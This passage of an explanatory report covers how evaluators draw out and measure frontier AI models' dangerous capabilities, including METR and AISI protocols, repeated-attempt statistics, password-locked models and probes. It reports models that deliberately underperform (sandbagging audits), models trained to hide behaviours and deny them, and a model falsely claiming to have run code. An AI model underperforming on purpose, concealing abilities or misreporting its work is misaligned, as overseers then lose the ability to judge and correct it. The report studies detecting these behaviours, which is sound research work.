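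Low-tier crashes roughly doubled, while complete takeovers (tier 5) went from zero to ten. Anyone watching only tier 5 would have had no warning of this change. The lower tiers gave some warning, though probably not enough to predict its size.

Epoch AI notes that when two models both score close to the maximum on a test, the test can't show how far apart they are. This is one reason some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 until harder tests separated them.

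### Who has to keep looking after release?

If users can find abilities that developers missed, someone has to monitor models after they go on sale. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software also recommends that manufacturers evaluate performance in groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex and age. Because patients and equipment change, it recommends that manufacturers plan how they will monitor a device in use. Separate FDA guidance covers "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer update a model without a new application if the agency has approved the type of change and the tests for it in advance.

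All of this concerns how well a device performs its declared task. If a diagnostic network encodes race but is equally accurate for every group, its manufacturer has nothing to report. Monitoring error rates by group could reveal some of the harm from a shortcut, but not the ability that the shortcut relies on.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign its safety chapter agree to do open-ended testing that might uncover unexpected behaviour. They also agree that, after release, they will monitor their models, report serious incidents within days, and give enough independent evaluators free access. They must update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

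Developers' frameworks have set similar timetables. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from later that year, Anthropic called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Both companies set these intervals because people can get better at using a model even when its weights stay the same, as they did with step-by-step prompting.

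These frameworks concentrate on a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The European code singles out four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign it must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a model's ability to infer strangers' income or home town from their posts is not among the four. Staab's team, a group of outside researchers, found that ability and told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing.

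Outsiders' access to a model limits what they can find. Anyone who can send text to a model can repeat Staab's test. Chen's and Yan's experiments required access to the model's internal features, so they used models with published weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, though, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use.

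## How do evaluators draw out what a frontier model can do?

A language model will attempt almost any task someone can describe to it, so the hard part of testing one is interpreting its failures. The model may lack the ability, but the prompt may also be confusing, a tool may be broken, or the time limit may be too short. Evaluators use capability elicitation to rule out those other explanations, so that the score comes closer to what a determined user could achieve.

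### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an example protocol that covers every stage. It starts from the threat of an AI system that can carry out a harmful project on its own, for example after someone steals its weights and gives it instructions.

The evaluators then need tasks, and METR's range from questions that take a skilled person a couple of minutes to projects that take weeks, such as finding a flaw in a network and writing a worm to exploit it. The evaluators hold some tasks back as a test set and use the others, the development set, to improve the set-up. If they tuned the set-up on the test tasks, the final score would partly reflect tricks that work only on those tasks.

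For the first attempt, METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation recommend a model fine-tuned to follow instructions and use tools. It should at least be able to reason in writing, run commands on a computer and manage tasks too long for it to take in at once. The evaluators then find out why it failed, and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluators do |
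|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it, even during the final test, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then count any remaining cases as failures |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks only |

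METR counts a refusal as a success, although a model that refuses a task hasn't shown that it could do it. METR reasons that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal, and that anyone who stole the weights could do that. In its notes on the guidelines, METR acknowledges that evaluators will overestimate the model if they wrongly treat a failure as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss an easily fixed weakness.

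The evaluators keep improving the set-up until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or the top five if new types keep appearing. Then they run the test set. Identical runs can give very different results, so one run of each task may not be enough. If the 95% confidence interval still includes the danger threshold, the evaluators either repeat all the tasks or treat the model as having crossed it.

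METR's example score is a length of time. Level *L* contains tasks that take a person between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes. If a model succeeds on every task at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that, its success rates add up to 3.34, and its score is 4^3.34 minutes, or about 1.7 hours. In 2024, METR thought a model scoring under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe.

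The final report explains why each imperfect test run fell short. The evaluators also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it. Evaluators can check the procedure on a model that shows a known ability only when given a password. *The Elicitation Game* uses this approach to compare elicitation methods.

METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

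The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a checklist that puts more emphasis on experimental method. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends choosing a suitable baseline, running a pilot study and reporting failed techniques so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI also uses elicitation to model different attackers. An amateur with a chatbot and a well-funded group with specialist knowledge may get very different results from the same model, so a single score can't describe the risk from both.

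### What evaluators can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Besides instructions like "Let's think step by step", AISI's evaluators use prompts that encourage a model to plan or to break a task into parts. Prompts can also include worked examples, which are especially useful for a model that has only learned to predict text, with no training as an assistant.

Evaluators can also give the model more tokens, so that it can write out more reasoning, try a second approach and check its work. On a long task, though, the transcript may exceed the amount of text the model can take in, so the software has to shorten or summarise the earlier parts.

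That software is part of the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In the simplest kind, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. More complex scaffolds run several copies of the model in different roles, such as planning, acting and reviewing the results.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can fix bad habits that no prompt reliably prevents, such as ignoring a tool or giving up early. It can also teach the model something new, so evaluators need to report how much training they did and on what examples.

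Finally, evaluators may test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has little or no training to refuse harmful requests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, the finished model refused. This showed that the refusal training worked, but not whether the model could have run a campaign. The helpful-only version attempted the task but fell well short of the level needed to run a campaign autonomously.

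The same problem arises when a developer adds safeguards outside the model. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, released to a few trusted partners, lacks those safeguards. A low score from Fable 5 on a hacking test might only mean that the safeguards had blocked the work.

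Even a helpful-only model may sometimes refuse or make a poor effort, so evaluators need to check the transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's safety report, quotes Anthropic's description of such a check. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only one. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. This is much cheaper than having people read every transcript, but it depends on the grading model to notice a subtle lack of effort.

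### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails at a task may still be dangerous if a user can keep trying. If it succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that it fails *k* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.02, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, 35 give about 51%, and 100 give 87%.

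The 87% matters when someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker finds out immediately whether an exploit works, so 99 failures may only waste time and money. This is why Anthropic could use about a thousand runs to search for flaws in OpenBSD. Even if each run had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of finding it.

Someone who asks for 100 plans for a difficult laboratory procedure, by contrast, may be unable to tell which would work. They can then only choose one at random, and their chance of success is still 2%. An imperfect check helps somewhat. If an expert recognises every correct plan but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, they would accept about two correct plans and ten wrong ones, so an accepted plan would work about one time in six.

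The formula also assumes that *p* applies to a single task. If a model scores 2% on a benchmark because it has a 2% chance of solving each task, 100 attempts at each would solve most of them. But if it always solves the same 2% of tasks and never solves the others, it will still score 2% after 100 attempts. Evaluators therefore need to record results for each task separately.

In the AISI-led study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps models to know when an answer is right. They let models submit answers repeatedly to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic fields. Between the first submission and the last, the share of attempts that included a correct answer rose by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the software told the models whether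 each answer was correct.

A hacker often gets this kind of feedback from the target, but someone with a hard academic question usually doesn't. Even the 9.3-point gain depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

### How much does elicitation add?

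Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare the methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed improvements from tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and generating new training data. Since researchers had measured these on different tasks, the team converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how much more computing a developer would need in training to get the same improvement.

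If a new prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, for example, and a model trained with ten times as much compute scores 50% without it, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is 10. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, some enhancements improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost.

METR (2024) ran successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With the same simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's additional training improved results about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did with METR's best scaffold.

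METR then added better tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. So most of the gain came from basic training in following instructions and using tools. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so it may have underestimated that model. Two publicly available scaffolds did worse than METR's simple one, which suggests that a poor set-up can easily hide part of what a model can do.

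*Frontier Lag* credits METR with showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the choice of model version. The GPT-4 results don't support that claim, because the two effects were about the same size.

Recent models can make use of much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with these larger budgets. They also let the models submit repeatedly and summarised earlier work when a transcript became too long. The table shows the average gain beyond the usual budget, or beyond the top of the usual range.

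| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Expanded budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

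Scores on the two programming tests probably rose little because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget more than 600 times as large, so extra tokens don't help with every task. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems, and a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

For hacking, even very large token budgets may be too small. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results from ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens in 2024, though on different tasks. Newer models also tend to achieve more with a large budget, because they can solve harder tasks. An evaluator who keeps using the same small budget may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

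The benefit of spending more on each attempt can differ between attack and defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the money and tokens spent on each attempt. Spending more did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score there at a lower cost than some of its competitors.

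Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds each on the same general-assistant tasks, which require skills such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so a scaffold with a separate planning step may have made up for some of the missing reasoning. The results are still evidence against the idea that better models need less elicitation. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 gained the most of the three Anthropic models, although Starace had predicted smaller gaps for the most capable models.

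The gap was larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Starace cites research in which the model solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

### What developers promise to do before release

The major developers' safety policies all discuss elicitation, in varying detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of the most specific rules, OpenAI's, which says that tests should approximate the full capability an adversary could extract. Testers should use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning, since anyone could then fine-tune the model.

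The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly called for tests on models without safety training, because attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights. It also required evaluators to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific, saying that the company seeks to equip models with appropriate scaffolds and other aids. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers who sign its safety chapter for elicitation that is at least state of the art. It also asks them to match the effort realistic attackers could manage and the set-up in which people are expected to use the model.

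These rules leave a lot to the evaluators' judgment. None of them sets a number of attempts or a token budget, although both can change the result considerably. Evaluators may also have too little time. In 2024, METR had only about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 models, and many of the models' failures still looked fixable at the end. OpenAI's policy partly allows for such problems by treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

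### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

The conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 for dangerous biology capabilities depend heavily on the threshold used. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are again one model with different safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial research in biology or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos, so Anthropic needs to know what the model can do without Fable's safeguards.

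Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with new ones. It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgment but doubted that the tests would catch a step change in advance.

This doubt is reasonable, because evaluators can't build a new weapon to check its design and have to rely on safer substitutes. Questions with known answers measure existing knowledge, but the higher threshold concerns things nobody has done. Experts can judge a model's ideas on paper, but they may disagree about whether an unfamiliar one would work.

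Abilities can also improve a lot from one model to the next, as exploit-writing did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Evaluators noticed that change because a working exploit is easy to recognise. A similar improvement in biology might be much harder to see.

The threshold has also changed. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. Under version 3.3 of its policy, it now asks whether the model could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz says this threshold is strictly harder to cross and objects that expertise may not be the only obstacle that matters.

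A model might speed up a competent team's work without replacing any of its experts. Evaluators would have had to test for that kind of help under the older wording, but under the newer wording it would not count as crossing the threshold, however well they had elicited it.

### Searching for abilities that nobody listed

An evaluation designed around a particular danger can find only what its designers thought to test. METR acknowledges that its protocol for autonomous systems would miss a narrow scientific skill that helped someone create a new weapon, or an ability to make convincing deepfakes. Better prompts and larger budgets don't solve this, because they improve performance only on the tasks the evaluators chose. For example, more elicitation on a diagnostic test would not have revealed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays.

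Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a language model come up with the tasks. One model, the "scientist", receives a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. The software finds the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist discards the new one if it isn't "interestingly new". A second model, the "subject", then attempts the task several times. The software records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure.

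Lu and colleagues first used GPT-4o in both roles. In 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations. About one in five proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search was far from complete.

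The results depended considerably on which model acted as scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist, the search produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups. Many were more abstract or unusual, such as designing a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. Any single model evidently proposes a limited range of tests, so Lu and colleagues suggest using several.

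People who reviewed the tasks from the first experiment judged 92% of them clear and valid. Their verdicts on the subject's answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, but less often on very difficult tasks, and the automatic scoring tended to be too generous. This is a serious weakness for discovering surprising abilities, which are most likely to show up on difficult tasks.

One of the paper's examples of success is doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The front view is 7 units high, with a 3-unit-high triangle on top of a 4-unit-high square, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no object fits both. Lu and colleagues still present the model's answer, a pyramid, as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

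The search also requires a way to score the answers. If the scientist had proposed identifying patients' race from X-rays, neither a program nor another language model could have marked the answers without the patients' records, and a judge relying on radiologists' knowledge might have rejected the task as impossible. Gichoya's team could measure the ability because the hospitals had recorded each patient's race. Lu and colleagues used only text tasks with a single response, so their system couldn't have tested images or long projects anyway.

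Other methods search more systematically within narrower limits. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), researchers used a language model to divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write more than 8,500 tasks. Their program saves money by estimating a model's performance across the whole field from the capabilities tested so far and using that estimate to choose what to test next. This can reveal an unexpected strength or weakness in mathematics, but would miss abilities in other fields.

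In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) use a model's internal activity to find gaps in benchmarks. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity down into many separate patterns, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. By recording which concepts become active during a benchmark, researchers can find relevant concepts that it hardly tests. Someone still has to write a test for each missing concept, and the method requires access to the model's internal activity.

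Developers also learn about new abilities by having people use a model for real work before release. Anthropic reports that, during such testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Specialists can bring problems that a general-purpose test designer wouldn't think of, and they are better placed than an automatic scorer to judge the answers. But they will mostly find abilities that are useful in their own work, since an engineer moving a company's software to a new system, for example, has no reason to check whether the model can work out where a stranger lives.

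## When does a failed attempt show that a capability is absent?

If a model fails at a task 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 6%. More attempts would reduce that uncertainty. The larger doubt is whether the evaluators asked in a way that could have worked, and repeating the same test can't settle that.

### No successes in 50 attempts

As in the earlier calculation for repeated attempts, a model with the same chance *p* of success each time fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get an upper limit at 95% confidence, evaluators find the value of *p* at which a run of failures this long would happen only 5% of the time. For 50 attempts,

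(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the limit at about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their first series of keyhole operations.

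| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) uses 2.5% instead of 5%, as in an ordinary two-sided interval. This raises the limit for 50 attempts to 7.1%, so evaluators should state which version they used.

A low success rate can easily go unnoticed. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of failing 50 attempts in a row.

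The limit also depends on what the evaluators repeated. If the model fails one task 50 times, the limit applies only to that task. If it fails once at each of 50 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, the limit applies to its average success rate across the pool, but the pool could still contain a few tasks that the model solves every time.

### What repetition can't test

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but if a tool is broken or the prompt is misleading, all 50 may fail for the same reason.

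Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that if it does, it would succeed on 30% of attempts with a good set-up. They also think there is a 20% chance that their set-up hides the ability completely. After 10 failures, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 18%. After 50 failures it is 17%, and after a million it is still 17%, because almost all of the remaining probability comes from the possibility that the set-up is at fault. If the chance of a bad set-up were 10% instead, the probability after 50 failures would be 9%.

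In practice, nobody knows whether the chance of a bad set-up is 20% or 2%. The best way to estimate it is to try the same methods on models known to have a hidden ability and count how often they find it.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Their models performed at full strength when the prompt contained a password, and about as badly as a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without the password, mainly by fine-tuning each model on demonstrations (worked examples of good answers).

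| Task | Demonstrations needed for most of the recovery | Best result from these demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | often one | close to full performance |
| Maths problems | often one | close to full performance |
| Explaining mistakes in code | often one | well short of full performance |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | a few hundred | close to full performance |

The multiple-choice questions probably took more demonstrations because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. For explaining mistakes, the reference answers seem to have been hard for the models to imitate. When the researchers used demonstrations from a model with the same locked skill, they recovered nearly all of the performance on every task.

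Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's level but often left them far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Unlocking one ability often unlocked others. A model fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from one branch of maths usually did as well across all of maths as a model fine-tuned on demonstrations from every branch. This worked even when each branch had its own password, and also between maths and coding. Results varied more on the exam questions. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

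For some tasks, nobody can write a good demonstration but someone can tell whether an answer is right. So the researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It worked much less well on maths, because the locked model gave too few correct answers for training to strengthen. The same problem could arise with abilities beyond those of any human expert, since nobody could supply demonstrations and the model might rarely succeed by chance.

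In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues likewise recovered locked abilities by fine-tuning on a few examples. They also had some success training models to stop refusing requests, which doesn't require demonstrations of the tested task. That method failed in a later test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), perhaps because the earlier studies had often used training requests much closer to the test questions.

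### When the evaluators don't know which model to suspect

Greenblatt's team knew that every model it tested had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI test in which the testers lacked that knowledge. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have, to simulate deliberate underperformance. Another team had to work out which two.

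The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and described one of the two underperformers as "the only model that should be deployed". After another 80 person-hours, in which it was allowed to fine-tune the models, it had classified two of the five correctly.

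Changing the prompt gave misleading results. The team expected a new prompt to improve an underperforming model more than a harmless one, but some harmless models improved more than one of the underperformers, even with prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. One harmless model was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger, and the team found its mistakes suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

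Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was far more effective. It fully restored both underperforming models' performance on the tests where they had been holding back, except for the hacking exercises, where the team ran out of time to try it. One of the models had held back on those too, and when the researchers later tried the method there, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

The method also raised some harmless models' scores, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. This makes it a poor test for deception, but it can still measure ability, because the higher score shows what the model can do regardless of what had been holding it back.

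Gains on one task carried over to others less reliably than in Greenblatt's experiments. One worked science answer raised the hacking score by 17 points for the model that underperformed on many tests, but worked answers from other tests made no difference for the model that underperformed only on hacking. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model fine-tuned on harmless tasks will show its full ability on a dangerous one.

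### Do planted abilities resemble natural ones?

An ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one hidden for another reason. Greenblatt and colleagues list several differences. A password is a simple trigger, whereas a natural ability might depend on context in more complicated ways. They had also recently trained their models on the locked skill, which may have made it easier to recover.

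The team tested part of this worry with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned the skill first and were locked later. Fairly few demonstrations were still enough to unlock all of them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found the opposite difference between planted and natural knowledge. They applied three "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to delete particular facts from a model, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and tested it on the rest. When the model had learned the facts from its original training text, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy. When the researchers had planted the facts by training the model on invented people's birthdays,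 fine-tuning recovered less than 35% for two of the three methods.

Planted abilities aren't always easier to recover than natural ones, and a method's success rate on them is only a rough guide to its success rate on natural ones. Natural examples would be better, but researchers know only about those that someone has already found. For example, GPT-3-era models' ability to solve word problems was hidden until somebody asked them to think step by step. A collection of such cases leaves out any ability that every method has missed.

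### Did fine-tuning reveal the ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning is the strongest of these methods, but it can teach a model something new. After one demonstration, most of the models in AISI's test won or drew nearly every game of noughts and crosses. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had been shown. The results may therefore be no evidence of how well the models could play before the demonstration.

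Scores before and after training can't separate the two cases, but the speed of learning can help. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* measures how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. For each example, the researchers record the model's loss just before it trains on that example. The loss is the number of bits of information the model is missing about the right answer, so it is 2 bits for a pure guess among four options. They add up these losses and subtract what the fully trained model would lose on the same number of new examples:

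EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*(test)

Two models might each start by guessing among four options, train on 100 examples, and end with a loss of 0.2 bits.

| | Loss during training | Total loss | Final model's loss on 100 new examples | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability revealed | 2 bits on the first example, then 0.2 | 21.8 bits | 20 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Ability taught | falls evenly from 2 to 0.2 | 110 bits | 20 bits | 90 bits |

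The two models have identical scores before and after, but one needed only a small adjustment and the other had to learn the subject. Memorising random answers would give an EDL near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

Quick improvement doesn't always show that a model already had an ability. A model may improve quickly at first just because it has learned the required answer format, and one example can be enough to teach a very simple rule, as in noughts and crosses. Still, *Bits That Count* reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result from limiting how many of a model's weights could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, out of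 the billions in a typical language model, closed up to half the gap between the untuned and fully tuned models. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of weights.

To judge how little is little enough, researchers need a comparison with a case where the ability is known to be absent, and they have tried several such comparisons.

Deeb and Roger tested models on facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of different historical events. If fine-tuning a model on some of these facts raises its accuracy on the rest, it must have known the rest already. They checked this with invented birthdays that a model had never seen. After fine-tuning on some of the birthdays, the model got at most 31.2% of the others right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

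This is the cleanest control available for knowledge, but it doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some problems will always help with others.

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability by training a second model, one that lacks the ability, on the same data. If the second model improves just as fast, the ability is coming from the data. The X-ray researchers used the same reasoning when they compared a diagnostic network with one trained on everyday photographs. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text without material about potentially dangerous biology, which makes these models an unusually good comparison. They resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. When developers try to suppress knowledge after a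 model has learned it, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can usually bring it back.

But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. A search tool could supply that information, so a test without one would have underestimated what a user could do.

**Another control is to train the same model on behaviours it lacks.** Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used both this control and the previous one in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained only a small random share of the adjustable weights, then divided the resulting score by the score after training all of them. A behaviour that the model already has in some form should require training fewer weights.

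One of their models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight Chinese model. A large automated search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the weights raised the false claims about code to 0.64 of their full level but left the other two behaviours at 0.00. When all the weights were trained, the model learned all three behaviours and the difference disappeared.

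This is encouraging because nobody had planted the behaviour. In a separate test on planted behaviours, ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the models that had the behaviours from those that didn't, but limited fine-tuning succeeded. However, almost any language model can write an angry reply or a false claim, so the method measured the models' tendencies rather than their skills. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

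Slow learning is weaker evidence that a capability is absent than fast learning is that one is present. *DETER* (2026) describes models whose developers had removed a subject from the training text and also suppressed learning about it. By the paper's measure, the subject was more than twice as hard to teach to these models as to models whose training text merely lacked it. How fast a model learns therefore depends on how easily it can be changed, as well as on what it has already learned.

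### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for an ability that prompting missed by examining or altering the model's internal activity. This has sometimes worked very well, but the results depend heavily on the tool and on what researchers compare it with.

The clearest success comes from *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. An AI investigator questions each model and then lists its best guesses at the behaviour. The investigator can also steer the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that is meant to make it more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares two versions of this steering on a model with 70 billion weights.

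| Investigator's tools | Hidden behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Questions only | 42–44% |
| Questions and the original steering tool | 35–39% |
| Questions and the new steering tool | 83–91% |

The new tool roughly doubled the success rate, while the original did slightly worse than no steering. According to the paper, the improvement came from both a better way of applying the pattern and better examples for calculating it. Anyone who had tried only the original tool might have concluded that steering doesn't work.

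Probes can also reveal information that a model doesn't express reliably. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests into eight classes by the kind of outside help a model would need to answer them. Probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, using the internal activity of models from four open-weight families just before they began to answer. The probes identified the class with high accuracy, but the same models were much less reliable when asked to name it in words. Part of this gap may come from the probes' training on labelled examples, rather than from anything the models had worked out but failed to say.

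In the AISI game, prompting completely missed the model that underperformed on many tests, but probes trained to detect dishonesty gave it high scores. The probes failed to catch the other model and gave false alarms whenever a model used many double negatives. The evaluators didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct warning.

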